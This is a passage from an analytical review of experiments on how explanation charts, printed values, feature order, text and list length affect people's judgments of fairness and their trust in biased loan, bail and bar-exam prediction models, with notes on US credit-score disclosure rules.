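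The loan results may not carry over to a model that uses past arrests. Attending a women's college has no obvious connection with repaying a loan, so people can easily reject it as a factor once they learn that it is a proxy for sex. The number of past arrests, however, can be both a proxy for race and a reasonable predictor of reoffending. Most people consider a defendant's criminal history fair to use, and many would probably still do so after learning that it correlates with race. Disclosing the correlation might therefore change their fairness ratings less than it did for the university model.

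*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) tested a severe racial bias in predictions about the US bar exam, which people must pass to become lawyers. The model predicted failure for every Black man and success for everyone else. All 83 participants saw candidates' profiles and the predictions. One group also saw statistics about the model's accuracy, and another saw those statistics, charts comparing the candidate with others, and short profiles of similar people. None of this information showed which features the model used.

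Participants who saw only the profiles and predictions rated the model's racial fairness 3.9 out of 7 on average, while both other groups rated it 4.8. Nobody worked out exactly how the model made its predictions. An accurate importance chart would have made this easy, because only race and gender would have had bars. The difference in ratings is tentative, since it was the only significant one among four questions about fairness, and its p-value of 0.035 would not pass a correction for four tests. But it suggests that people may feel reassured by an explanation that contains plenty of accurate information but omits the one fact they need.

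### When there is a bar for sex or race

The opposite mistake is to treat a bar for sex or race as proof of discrimination. The bar is at least relevant evidence. If it comes directly from the model's weights, as in the loan experiment, the model does use the attribute. Other charts are approximations and can be wrong about whether the model uses it.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) gives the example of a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history but not race. Because these features are correlated with race, a simpler model that imitates its predictions might use race instead. This could produce the false explanation that someone is likely to be arrested because they are Black. According to the paper, ProPublica made this kind of mistake when it built a linear model of COMPAS scores that depended on race and then accused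 COMPAS of depending on race. Observational SHAP can similarly give a bar to a feature the model ignores.

An accurate bar still doesn't show whether using the attribute harms anyone. Risk tools that ignore gender tend to overestimate how likely women are to reoffend. A model that includes gender can correct this, and its chart would then show gender lowering a woman's predicted risk. The Wisconsin court accepted the use of gender in COMPAS because it made the predictions more accurate, but did not rule on whether this violated the constitutional right to equal protection.

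Without further information, people usually assume that attributes such as race and gender should be left out. In *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, Nyarko, Goel and Sommers (2021) asked a representative sample of 1,009 people in the United States to choose between two tools for assessing defendants before trial. Half chose between a tool that considered race and one that did not, and the other half made the same choice about gender. Among those who received no further information, 90% preferred the tool that ignored race and 65% preferred the one that ignored gender.

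Other participants first read a short argument that ignoring race could harm Black defendants. Police may arrest Black men for minor offences that they overlook in white men, so the same number of arrests may indicate less risk for a Black man. A similar passage explained how ignoring gender could harm women. The average preference then moved close to neutral for both race and gender. Nyarko and colleagues found similar shifts among computer scientists and lawyers.

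Another part of the survey suggests that people expect by default that a tool that uses race will hurt Black defendants. Some participants were told that the tool would release fewer Black defendants than one that ignored race, and their preferences were almost identical to those of participants who were told nothing about its effects. People might well interpret a bar for race in the same way, but the survey had no charts, and it asked which tool people preferred, not whether a particular model was biased.

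People may not always be wrong to infer discrimination from a race bar, since some reject any use of race. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) found that people disagree about whether it is fair to favour disadvantaged groups. Across two experiments, 1,193 participants read about hiring or bail algorithms that favoured groups that had faced discrimination in the past, favoured historically privileged groups, or treated everyone equally. In hiring, liberals rated the algorithms that favoured disadvantaged groups as positively as those that treated everyone equally, while conservatives rated them as negatively as those that favoured privileged groups. For bail, racial minorities approved of the algorithms that favoured disadvantaged groups, but the racial majority did not. Two people could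 therefore agree that a race bar helps Black defendants and still disagree about whether it is evidence of discrimination.

The loan experiment provides little evidence about this mistake, because both models were biased against women. People who called the model unfair because of the gender bar were right by the researchers' standard, but they might have said the same about a model that used gender to correct an error in women's records. In an experiment on chart design, some participants did call a fair model discriminatory. For criminal-risk predictions, a useful test would compare two models with race bars of the same length, one that increased a racial disparity and one that reduced it. If participants rated both models equally unfair, the researchers would also have to ask whether participants had misunderstood the bar or objected to any use of race.

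## Chart type, printed values and visual complexity

In the loan experiment by Goyal and colleagues, everyone who saw an explanation saw the same kind of bar chart, so the results can't show whether another design would have exposed the bias better. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman and colleagues showed different groups different displays of the same loan recommendations, then measured how well people understood the model, how biased they thought it was and how much they trusted it.

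The model was heavily biased by sex and age. In a test set, it recommended loans to 24% of men and 1.4% of women, a parity ratio of about 0.06, compared with 0.35 in the census records. It also recommended loans to 27% of people over 37 and 5.4% of those under 37. Sex and age were two of the five features shown.

Six of the seven scenarios described one applicant each, three men and three women. The other paired a man and a woman who were identical except for their sex, and the model approved only one of them. Participants could have noticed the bias from this pair even if they learned nothing from the charts, so the study may understate how much the choice of display matters when people see only unrelated applicants.

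### Six displays of the same predictions

Kaufman and colleagues catalogued 26 displays from 20 software tools and chose six that covered most of the differences in design:

- LIME draws a separate bar for each feature, pointing left or right. Beside the bars are a small chart of the predicted probabilities and a table of the applicant's details.
- A SHAP waterfall plot arranges the bars as steps from the base value to the prediction.
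- A SHAP force plot joins the bars into one horizontal strip. Features that raise the prediction are on the left, those that lower it are on the right, and the two sides meet at the prediction.
- ELI5 prints each feature's contribution in a coloured table without bars.
- Ceteris-paribus profiles have a small graph for each feature. It shows how the prediction would change if that feature changed and the others stayed the same.
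- Anchors states a rule, such as "if the applicant works under 30 hours a week, the model refuses", and gives examples of people who do and don't fit it.

The researchers kept the features in the same order and used the same contribution values in every display that showed them. The LIME group was therefore a test of LIME's visual design, not of how LIME calculates those values.

The comprehension score is the number of correct answers to three questions: whether the model would approve the loan, which feature mattered most, and which features pushed the model towards each decision. The perceived bias score is the total number of critical answers to the four yes-or-no questions, with a maximum of 28. The trust score is the sum of five ratings per scenario, including how much people trusted the model to decide on loans for themselves and for others. The table shows the averages for the 438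 people in this part of the study, about 73 for each display.

| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 table | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors rules | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

The type of display significantly affected comprehension, perceived bias and trust. People who saw one of the four displays that show contributions directly scored an average of 39.0 on comprehension, compared with 23.5 for those who saw one of the other two. They also perceived more bias (13.9 against 11.2, on average) and trusted the model less (49.9 against 56.1).

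Part of the gap in comprehension comes from the choice of questions. Two of the three questions are about the size or direction of each feature's contribution, which LIME, SHAP and ELI5 show but ceteris-paribus profiles do not. Readers of the profiles had to estimate a feature's importance from how much its graph went up and down. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that the profiles were not meant to show importance and that other questions might suit them better.

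The profiles also contain the most direct evidence of bias, because the graph for sex shows the prediction for the applicant as a woman and as a man, with everything else unchanged. In the reoffending study by Dodge and colleagues, a sentence with similar information about race helped people identify the predictions that depended on race. Yet people who saw the profiles perceived the least bias of any group. This may be because they had five graphs to compare and no sentence identifying the important one.

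No group saw a plain bar chart. LIME comes closest, but it also included the probabilities and the table, which some of its readers specifically called helpful. These additions may partly explain LIME's lead in comprehension.

### Two pictures of the same SHAP values

The waterfall and force plots show the same attributions, but perceived bias was 12.6 with the waterfall plot and 15.0 with the force plot. This amounts to one more critical answer in every three scenarios. Comprehension was almost the same for both plots, so a better understanding of the model can't explain the difference.

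The difference may also be due to chance. The article reports a test of all six displays together but not of this pair. That test implies a standard deviation of roughly 7.6 for individual scores, which gives a p-value of about 0.06 for the difference between the two SHAP plots. This difference would be far from significant after correcting for the fifteen possible pairs of displays. The 4.5-point gap between the force plot and the ceteris-paribus profiles would remain significant after the same correction.

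A later study, *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* (Collaris, Liang and colleagues, 2026), tested how accurately 546 people read both plots and plain bars across two experiments. The model predicted Boston house prices from twelve features, and nobody judged its fairness. Each person saw two of the three displays and answered nine questions about each. The table shows the chance that a typical participant in the first experiment would answer correctly, calculated from the published statistical model.

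| Question | Plain bars | Waterfall plot | Force plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which features matter most | 87% | 88% | 77% |
| Whether a feature raises or lowers the price | 44% | 47% | 44% |
| What several features do together | 49% | 56% | 40% |

Although the waterfall plot shows how the contributions add up to the prediction, its readers were not significantly better than readers of plain bars at answering questions about combined effects. The force plot was clearly worse for identifying the most important features, especially when people saw it first. In the second experiment, Collaris and colleagues flipped the waterfall plot to read from top to bottom and moved the force plot's positive features to the right. Neither change noticeably improved people's answers. Familiarity with charts made no difference, and people who knew more about AI did slightly worse. The researchers tentatively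 recommend plain bars.

Scores for direction were low because two of the four questions asked what would happen to the predicted price if a feature increased, which no one can tell from SHAP values alone. Even so, 91% of participants thought they knew. Someone looking at a loan chart could make the same mistake and read the bar for sex as the amount a woman loses by not being a man. In the invented lender's SHAP chart, the woman's bar for sex is −0.05, but a man with her income would score 0.10 more. Although the chart is accurate, this reader would think the direct bias was half as large as it is.

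These results cover only how accurately people read the displays, which doesn't seem to determine how much bias they perceive. The force plot was the hardest display to read in the house-price study, and people who saw it in the loan study reported the most bias.

### Comprehension, perceived bias and trust

People who understood the loan model better tended to trust it less. The correlation was modest (−0.28), so comprehension accounts for about 8% of the variation in trust. Kaufman and colleagues then tested whether perceived bias could explain the pattern. They used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two variables is explained by a third.

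Each additional point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect of comprehension on trust:

indirect effect = 0.27 × (−2.35) ≈ −0.63

After accounting for perceived bias, understanding the model better had no significant direct effect on trust (0.05). This suggests that understanding a biased model lowers trust by making the bias easier to see.

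The estimates fit some differences between the displays better than others. LIME readers scored 17.3 points higher on comprehension than readers of the ceteris-paribus profiles, so they should have reported about 10 points less trust, and the actual difference was 8.1. Comprehension differed slightly more between LIME and Anchors, by 18.2 points, but trust differed by only 3.7. The estimates also do not fit the two SHAP plots, where perceived bias differed but comprehension hardly did. If that difference in perceived bias is real, a display can affect perceived bias in some way that has little to do with comprehension.

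The analysis can't establish the direction of these links, because the researchers assigned people to displays but not to levels of comprehension or perceived bias. People who already distrust computers, for example, might study the charts more carefully, answer more questions correctly and give worse ratings, in which case distrust would lead to better comprehension rather than the other way around.

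The bias and trust scores are also hard to separate. The bias score includes the statement "This model is fair", and the trust score includes "Computer models can be trusted to make human decisions". Someone who thinks a computer should never decide on loans will probably reject both. Going by the reported figures, perceived bias accounts for about half of the variation in trust, so the two scores may partly reflect one general opinion of the model.

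Self-interest was even more strongly associated with the ratings than the display was. After each scenario, participants said whether the model would probably give them a loan and whether a refusal would be correct. Those who expected a loan, or who agreed that they should not get one, trusted the model much more (d = 1.26) and perceived much less bias (d = −0.98). This is partly because the questions overlap with the ratings, since a person who calls their own refusal correct has already expressed some trust. Still, real applicants have far more at stake, and their reactions to a chart may depend mainly on the outcome.

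Understanding and trust can also rise together. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people explanation charts for seven predictions, including one about credit risk. Everyone saw the charts both with and without a written explanation by a language model. The text raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and their trust in the prediction by 0.26 points. Unlike the loan study, this one was not designed to expose an unfair model, so people had less reason to become suspicious as they learned more.

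This does not necessarily contradict the loan result, for two reasons. First, Truss and colleagues asked people whether they understood but did not test them, and in the loan study the correlation between perceived and actual comprehension was only 0.33. Second, they told the language model to mention any gains in accuracy. For example, the text beside a chart for factory inspections said that such charts had raised the detection of defects from 82% to 93%. A claim like that could increase trust even if it taught people nothing about the model.

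### Three controlled experiments

To test for causal effects, Kaufman and colleagues ran three more comparisons using the same loan scenarios, each between two groups of about 75 people.

The experiment on printed values used the ceteris-paribus profiles. One group saw the ordinary graphs, while the other could hover over a graph to see the model's prediction and the feature's contribution, such as +0.07 for being 55 years old.

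The fairness experiment compared two models using the same display, which combined LIME's probability chart and table with a strip of bars like the force plot's. The researchers coloured the display purple and green because people had found SHAP's use of red for positive contributions confusing. One group saw the original model, and the other saw a model trained to satisfy demographic parity for both sex and age, which was only slightly less accurate (79.0% against 81.4%).

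The experiment on perceived bias kept the biased model and tested two changes to the composite display, each with a different group. One group could open a ceteris-paribus graph by hovering over a feature, because those graphs had been associated with low perceived bias. The other group saw a simplified version without the numbered axes, which earlier participants had not found very useful. The table shows the effects in standard deviations.

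| What changed | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed values added | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Fairer model, same display | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Extra graphs instead of a simpler display, same model | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

Printing the values had the expected effects on all three scores. But it also gave people the answers to the comprehension questions, because the ordinary profiles don't state the contributions or the exact prediction. The experiment shows that people can use this information when they have it, but not that a number is better than a bar of the right length, because the graphs had no bars for the contributions. A test of that would compare an ordinary importance chart with the same chart plus a number at the end of each bar.

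This experiment reused the ceteris-paribus group from the first part of the study as its comparison group. The two groups may therefore have taken part at different times, which makes other differences between them more likely than if the researchers had assigned people to the two versions at the same time.

The fairer model reduced perceived bias surprisingly little. People who saw a model that recommended loans to men and women at nearly equal rates rated bias a third of a standard deviation lower than people who saw one that recommended loans to 24% of men and 1.4% of women. A randomly chosen person who saw the biased model would perceive more bias than a randomly chosen person who saw the fairer one only about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

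The published p-values make the effects look more certain than they are. All the effects on perceived bias have p-values below 0.001, but with about 75 people per group, a difference of 0.22 would normally have a p-value of about 0.18. The published value makes sense if the analysis treated each person's seven answers as if they came from seven different people. One person's answers tend to be similar, so they provide less evidence than answers from seven people would.

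Counting each person once gives these approximate 95% confidence intervals for perceived bias:

- Printed values: −0.10 to +0.54
- Fairer model: −0.65 to −0.01
- Extra graphs: −0.59 to +0.05

If the published effect sizes were also calculated from single answers, the effects on people's average scores could be somewhat larger than these figures. The printed values and the extra graphs may still have had no effect on perceived bias.

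### Redesigning the display or repairing the model

Taken at face value, the redesigned display reduced perceived bias by 0.27, about four-fifths of the 0.33 reduction from the fairer model. A lender could apparently improve how fair it looks almost as much by changing its charts as by changing its decisions, and for much less money. Kaufman and colleagues warn designers about this possibility.

The intervals above overlap almost completely, so the comparison is very uncertain. The comparison also looks different for trust, which rose by 0.44 with the fairer model and 0.20 with the redesigned display. If perceived bias were the only reason for the change in trust, the two increases should have been closer. People may have had other reasons to trust the fairer model that a new display can't provide, such as agreeing with its recommendation.

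The researchers attribute the effect of the redesign to visual complexity, but the more complex version also added information, in graphs that showed how the prediction would change for a different age, education or sex. In principle, these graphs should have made the bias easier to find, since a reader could check how a woman's prediction would change if she were a man. Perceived bias may have fallen because the graphs distracted people from the bars, because a fuller explanation made the model look more carefully built, or because seeing how other features changed the prediction made sex seem less important.

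The two redesigns also differed in two ways, because one added graphs and the other removed the axes. Some people may never have opened the graphs, and for them the axes were the only difference. The biased-model group in the fairness experiment saw the same model with the original composite display, so comparing that group with each redesign would show whether the extra graphs lowered perceived bias, the missing axes raised it, or both. The article reports only the comparison between the two redesigns.

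The amount of information also seems to have affected participants' responses in Correll and colleagues' study of bar exam predictions. Participants who saw the most information agreed with the discriminatory model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other groups. They also trusted it more than people who saw only profiles and predictions did (25.3 against 16.8 on the study's trust scale).

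The amount of information mattered less for ratings of racial fairness. People who saw only the added accuracy statistics gave ratings as high as those who also saw charts and similar candidates. One of those statistics was an accuracy of 93.7%, which sounds high but is lower than the 94.8% a model would achieve by predicting that everyone passes. A reassuring number may therefore be enough to produce these ratings without any visual complexity. Neither study varied complexity while keeping the information the same. A researcher could do that by drawing the same attributions once as plain bars and once with gridlines, extra colours and a second copy of the values.

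Another problem is that sex appeared as a feature in every version, including the charts for the fairer model. The bias score counts a "yes" to the question "Do you think this model includes potentially discriminating factors?" Someone who sees sex and age on the list has good reason to say yes, even if the model treats people equally. Some participants called the fairer model discriminatory because these features were present. All 19 non-binary participants across the surveys described their model as discriminatory, whichever one they saw. This may help explain why a large improvement in the model had such a small effect on its bias score.

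The results are also hard to apply to lenders that leave sex out of their models, because every display showed a feature called "sex" that people could be suspicious of, and the better displays made its contribution easier to read. If the only sign of bias were a proxy for sex, printed values could raise comprehension without raising perceived bias.

The most important missing comparison is between different displays for a fair model. Only the composite display appeared with both the fair and the biased model, so the other results don't show whether a display helped people detect bias or made them more suspicious of any model. Suppose printed values raised the average bias score for a biased model from 10 to 12. If they also raised the score for a fair model from 7 to 9, people would be no better at telling the two apart, and the fair model would look more biased. If the fair model's score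 stayed at 7, the gap would grow from 3 points to 5, and the printed values would have helped people recognize the bias.

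## Order of features, and text instead of charts

Kaufman and colleagues listed the features in the same order in every display, so their loan study can't show whether order matters. Importance charts usually put the longest bar at the top, and many show only the first few features. A reader who looks only at the top might notice a protected attribute that ranks first but miss one that ranks eighth, and a chart limited to the top five would hide the eighth from every reader.

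No published experiment on loan or criminal-risk predictions appears to have shown some people bars sorted by importance and others the same bars in alphabetical or random order, so the available evidence is indirect.

### Attention and information

Sorting features by importance can affect fairness ratings by changing which features people notice first and by showing which ones matter most. In a bar chart, the lengths of the bars already show importance, so a researcher could shuffle the bars without removing any information. If the ratings then changed, the cause would be how people read the chart rather than the information in it.

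A ranked list without numbers can't be used to test whether order alone affects fairness ratings, because changing the order changes the information about the model. In the home-loan studies by Schoeffer and colleagues, gender came last of eleven features, which reassured many participants. If gender had come first, the list would have described a model that worked differently, and participants would have been right to change their ratings.

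The order of features should not matter to people who read the whole chart and judge it by their own principles. Someone who rejects any use of sex in a prediction will object wherever its bar appears, and someone who cares how much sex counts can look at the bar's length. Order should therefore affect only people who stop reading early or give too much weight to what they read first. Some people probably do stop early. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that many participants in an online study spent little time on the explanations and did not always consider them in detail.

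Sorting also makes it harder to compare applicants, because the bar for sex can be in different rows for two women whom the model penalizes equally for their sex. If sex were always in the same row, a reader could compare that row across ten charts and see the pattern. But a fixed order can make a large effect less prominent, such as the effect of dependants in the list Yurrita and colleagues wrote about Kim's loan.

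### Order effects outside credit and crime

People favour items near the top of other kinds of list. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) found that moving an answer up one place made people up to 30% more likely to choose it. Almost all the workers in its experiment scrolled from top to bottom, so they usually saw the top answers first. But when only two answers were visible, people tended to pick the last one. Choosing one answer from a list is also a different task from judging a model after reading several bars.

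*First Impressions* (2026) varied whether people saw an AI summary before or after user reviews of a product. The summary had more influence on their attitudes and intention to buy when they saw it first, but the reviews had the same influence in either position. This result is probably more relevant to whether people see a chart before or after an applicant's profile than to the order of the bars in the chart.

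Research on model explanations mostly predicts order effects rather than testing them. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) predicts that people reading a model made of if-then rules will favour the rules that come first. It also describes an experiment in which the usual order effect disappeared when the interface rearranged documents to counteract it. *Measuring the Impact of Explanation Bias* (2023), a study of recommender systems, acknowledges that people's reactions might depend on whether an item's good or bad points are listed first. Similarly, a loan chart could group all the bars that count against the applicant instead of mixing them with the favourable ones.

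The house-price study by Collaris and colleagues came closer to varying the order of features in an importance chart. The researchers flipped the waterfall plot, which did not noticeably improve people's answers. But they did not compare sorted with unsorted features, and a chart for a house-price model has no bar for race or sex that a reader might overlook.

Together, these studies make it plausible that the order of features affects fairness ratings, but they provide little evidence of how large the effect is. It could be negligible in a chart with five bars, which most people can take in at a glance, and larger in a chart with twenty.

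### Features that don't make the list

Shortening a list removes information, so it could affect even a careful reader. In the bail study by Lakkaraju and Bastani, law students were far more likely to trust a model when its explanation left out race and gender. A "top five" list could leave out a protected attribute without anyone intending to hide it. The students saw rules rather than a chart, though, and were not told that the explanation was incomplete. A chart could end with a bar labelled "seven other features", which might make people more cautious.

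*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) examines a related problem, in which people who understand an explanation draw conclusions about things it doesn't specify. A reader of a short list might reasonably conclude that each missing feature matters less than the listed ones, but would be wrong to conclude that the missing features have no effect or that their combined effect is small.

In criminal justice, the COMPAS experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues comes closest to testing the effect of shortening the feature list. Fairness ratings varied with the racial gap in false positive rates when people saw the full SHAP list, but not when they saw the short one. This result has statistical weaknesses, and because neither list included race, it can't show what happens when shortening removes a protected attribute.

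A cutoff also makes small changes in rank matter more. Describing age differently in the records can move it several places in a SHAP ranking, and with a cutoff that could determine whether age appears at all.

### The four reasons a US borrower receives

US law requires some explanations of credit scores to be short and sorted by importance. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, people can ask a credit reporting agency for their score and its "key factors". The U.S. Code's *Disclosures to consumers* defines these as all the relevant reasons that hurt that person's score, "listed in the order of their importance based on their effect".

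The agency can give no more than four key factors, but if the number of enquiries about a person's credit report lowered the score, the agency has to include that factor even as a fifth. Mortgage lenders who use credit scores have to pass on the same information.

People who are refused credit also receive the key factors. Under the U.S. Code's *Requirements on users of consumer reports*, lenders who turn someone down at least partly because of a credit report must disclose the score they used. According to Federal Reserve guidance, they must also disclose the key factors, with the same limit of four.

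Schoeffer and colleagues' ranking resembles these notices more than a bar chart does, because the law requires the notices to list factors in order but does not require them to show how much each factor mattered. However, their ranking described the whole model, while the key factors in a notice describe one person's score.

A list limited to four features can hide a large combined effect from the others. Suppose an applicant loses 30 points for late payments, 20 for high balances, 15 for a short credit history and 10 for new accounts. She also loses 9 points for each of three other features, all correlated with sex. Those three are left off her list, although together they take off 27 points, more than her high balances did. A complete bar chart would show all three, but the reader would still have to recognize them as proxies for sex and add them up.

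The list also leaves out every factor that helped the applicant. If the invented lender had to give key factors based on its SHAP values, the woman who earns $40,000 would get the list "sex, income". A man with the same income would get a list with only "income" on it, and no sign that being a man had helped him. A real US lender could not use sex this way, but a proxy that helps one group would be missing from that group's lists for the same reason.

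The definition doesn't specify how to measure a factor's effect, and different methods can produce different lists. If the lender multiplied each weight by the applicant's value, the woman would have no negative bars, so the lender would have no adverse factors to report, even though the model favours men.

For US credit scores, testing the length of the list would therefore be more useful than testing alphabetical order. Researchers could show people four, eight or all of the factors behind the same score and ask them to rate the model's fairness.

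### Text and scatterplots

Experiments have compared text with charts more directly than they have tested the order of features, though not with importance bars. In *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors*, van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2021) asked 80 people in the United States which features a model should use to predict loan repayment or reoffending. They excluded five who answered two comprehension questions incorrectly, leaving 75 for analysis.

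Participants saw information about the records, not predictions or attributions. Half saw scatterplots, and the other half saw text that summarised the data in three categories. They could switch between groups in the data, for example to compare the ages of male and female defendants. In each format, half the participants also saw the outcomes, with people who had repaid or reoffended shown separately from those who had not.

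Everyone judged five items about loans and five about crime, of three types:

- **Demographic:** age, divided by sex in both scenarios, by race for defendants and by US region for borrowers.
- **Domain-specific:** the number of prior convictions or the size of the loan.
- **Invented:** height and dominant hand for defendants, and weight and vegetarianism for borrowers. The researchers included these to check that people would reject irrelevant features.

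The lending records had no ages, so the researchers created them by rescaling borrowers' incomes. Any link between age and repayment in that scenario therefore reflected a link between income and repayment.

Van Berkel and colleagues fitted a statistical model to people's decisions to include or exclude each feature. Its starting point is a demographic feature in the lending scenario, shown as a scatterplot without outcomes. The coefficients are in log-odds, so *e* raised to a coefficient gives the number by which the odds of acceptance are multiplied. For text instead of a scatterplot in the lending scenario:

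demographic feature: e^(−0.82) ≈ 0.44

domain-specific feature: e^(−0.82 + 1.59) = e^0.77 ≈ 2.16

If someone had a 50% chance of accepting each feature after seeing a scatterplot, seeing text instead would lower that chance to 31% for the demographic feature and raise it to 68% for the domain-specific one. The reoffending scenario adds another 0.72 to the effect of text. The table shows how text multiplied the odds in each case.

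| Type of feature | Lending | Reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Domain-specific | 2.16 | 4.44 |
| Invented | 1.65 | 3.39 |

The 0.44 is only just statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.20 to 0.98. The difference between types of feature is more certain. The factor by which text multiplied the odds was 4.9 times as large for domain-specific features as for demographic ones, with an interval from about 2 to 12. The differences between the two scenarios in the table could easily be due to chance.

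Van Berkel and colleagues emphasise that, on average, people accepted more features when they saw text instead of scatterplots. They suggest that scatterplots made people less willing to accept features by showing differences between groups more clearly. This could explain the results for domain-specific features, but not for demographic features in lending, which people were more willing to accept after seeing a scatterplot.

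Another possibility is that the scatterplots were hard to read. Without outcomes, people who saw lending scatterplots were about as willing to accept demographic features as domain-specific ones. With text, the odds of acceptance were 3.4 times as high for domain-specific features as for demographic ones, which is closer to the views people express when they judge features without data. People who saw scatterplots with outcomes were the least confident in their decisions, and one called the graphs "incredibly difficult for me to decipher". If the difficulty of reading scatterplots explains the result, it may not apply to importance bars, which are much simpler.

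When participants saw scatterplots without outcomes, the odds of accepting a demographic feature were 3.3 times as high for reoffending as for lending. Showing the outcomes reduced this ratio to 1.3. People may be more willing to use personal characteristics to predict crime, but the two scenarios also used different features and groups, so the setting may not be the cause.

Participants also rated how fair it was to use each feature, from 0 to 100. Women gave an average rating of 52.9 and men 65.3, a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations. The article reports this difference as highly significant, but it prints the same test statistic for an unrelated comparison, so at least one is probably a misprint. People with a bachelor's or master's degree gave lower ratings than people who had finished only secondary school. Ratings fell slightly as skill at reading graphs rose, from 65 in the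 least skilled group to 55 in the most skilled. An experiment on charts could therefore get lower average ratings by recruiting more graduates or more women.

The researchers randomised the order of the features within each scenario but report no analysis of its effect. Participants saw one feature at a time, and one complained that this meant "missing the whole picture". An importance chart shows the features together, so people can weigh a feature they dislike against the others.

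### Text and bars

In *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?*, Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues (2023) compared text with bar charts. More than 1,500 people across three experiments chose which of two models should invest money. The bars showed each model's past returns for men and women, not feature importance.

Participants chose between a fair and a biased model, for themselves or for a client whose gender they did not know. The fair model gave both sexes the same return, for example 50%, while the biased model had a higher average return but favoured one sex, for example returning 40% to men and 80% to women. Participants saw these figures as text or as bars. The table shows how often they chose the fair model.

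| Experiment | People analysed | Display | Chose the fair model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,326 | Text | 49.8% |
| 1 | | Bars | 34.8% |
| 2 | 410 | Text, eight wordings | 41.0% |
| 2 | | Bars, four styles | 42.7% |
| 3 | 209 | Bars, no warning | 38.0% |
| 3 | | Bars, biased model labelled unfair | 54.2% |
| 3 | | Bars, fair model labelled unfair | 25.4% |

Text had a clear 15-point advantage in the first experiment, too large to be due to chance with so many participants. Gaba and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to calculate the difference between men's and women's returns when they read the numbers as text, while bars draw attention to the largest return. Participants' explanations of their choices give this some support. Those who compared men's and women's returns tended to choose the fair model more often than those who looked for the best return for their own sex, and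 looking for the best return was more common with bars.

The second experiment did not repeat the result. Bars did slightly better than text, but the difference was less than two points between two groups of about 205 people, which could easily be chance. The published p-value is below 0.001, but the researchers calculated it from 100 resampled versions of the data for each combination of display, bias and gender. More resamples would lower the p-value even with the same participants.

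Gaba and colleagues argue that the experiments don't contradict each other, because the first covered many levels of bias and the second only two. This is reasonable, but it also means the advantage of text depends on the numbers people see. In one of the two cases, the biased model returned 55% to one sex and 65% to the other, while the fair model returned 50% to both. The fair model was worse for both sexes, and only about a quarter of people chose it. In the other case, the biased model returned 35% and 85%, and 58% of people chose the fair model.

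These choices also reflect both judgments of fairness and preferences for higher returns, which a fairness question would separate. Someone can notice the bias, consider it unfair and still prefer the higher return. Self-interest had a large effect in the first experiment. Among people who invested for themselves, 26% of women and 17% of men chose the fair model when the biased one favoured their own sex, compared with 69% of women and 50% of men when it favoured the other sex. Everyone received the same pay whatever they chose.

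In the third experiment, a sentence beside the chart influenced which model people chose, even when the chart contradicted it. Labelling the biased model "unfair to a specific gender" increased choices of the fair model by 16 points. Putting the same label on the fair model reduced them by 13 points, although the bars showed that it treated men and women equally.

It is unclear how the results would apply to importance charts. The investment bars showed the outcomes for men and women side by side, so people could see the bias by subtracting one from the other. In an importance chart, direct bias appears as a single bar for sex. If people look mainly at the longest bar, a chart might make a large direct bias more obvious than text would, and a small one less obvious.

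The loan study by Kaufman and colleagues offers a closer comparison because two of its displays, ELI5's table of numbers and LIME's bars, showed the same attributions. People perceived almost the same amount of bias with each. The groups were too small to rule out a modest difference in either direction, but there was no sign that numbers reveal bias better than bars do.

### Explanations in sentences

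Language models can turn attributions into sentences, which lenders could send to applicants instead of charts. No published experiment appears to have tested whether people judge the fairness of credit decisions differently when they read such sentences instead of an attribution chart. Truss and colleagues always showed the language model's text beside a chart and measured understanding and trust. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024), a study of explanations for cancer-risk predictions, also measured comprehension and trust.

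One small study suggests that people may find text clearer than bar charts. In *A Mobile Application Front-End for Presenting Explainable AI Results in Diabetes Risk* (2026), 12 people tried an app that explained their diabetes risk. They rated the text 4.50 out of 5 for clarity and the bar chart 3.75, and they rated the combination of graphics and text 4.67 for helpfulness. Participants with less education initially found the graphs hard to understand on their own. With so few participants, these results only justify a larger test, and an explanation that seems clear may still fail to reveal a bias.

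A written explanation also has to put features in some order, and it often mentions only a few of them. If a paragraph names the three largest contributions and a chart shows ten, a difference in fairness ratings could come from the seven missing features. A fair comparison would give both groups the same features, in the same order and with the same numbers.

Text can also include facts that readers of a chart would need to know already. In the loan experiment by Goyal and colleagues, people had trouble recognizing a women's college as a proxy for sex. A written explanation could include both the fact that the applicant's college lowered her score and the fact that most of its students are women. This might help people notice the bias, but a chart with the same note beside the college's bar might work just as well.

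## Whether the charts lead to fairer decisions

A chart can convince people that a model is unfair without changing what they decide. A loan officer who objects to the model's use of sex still has to decide which of its refusals to overrule. The chart's bar for sex isn't enough to decide this, because it can be the same length whether or not the applicant's sex changed the outcome.

Reliance is the extent to which people follow an AI's recommendations. An explanation that only makes people suspicious will lead them to rely less on the AI overall, and so to override some correct recommendations along with the mistaken ones. To improve individual decisions, an explanation has to help people tell which recommendations are correct.

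### Same recommendations, different reasons

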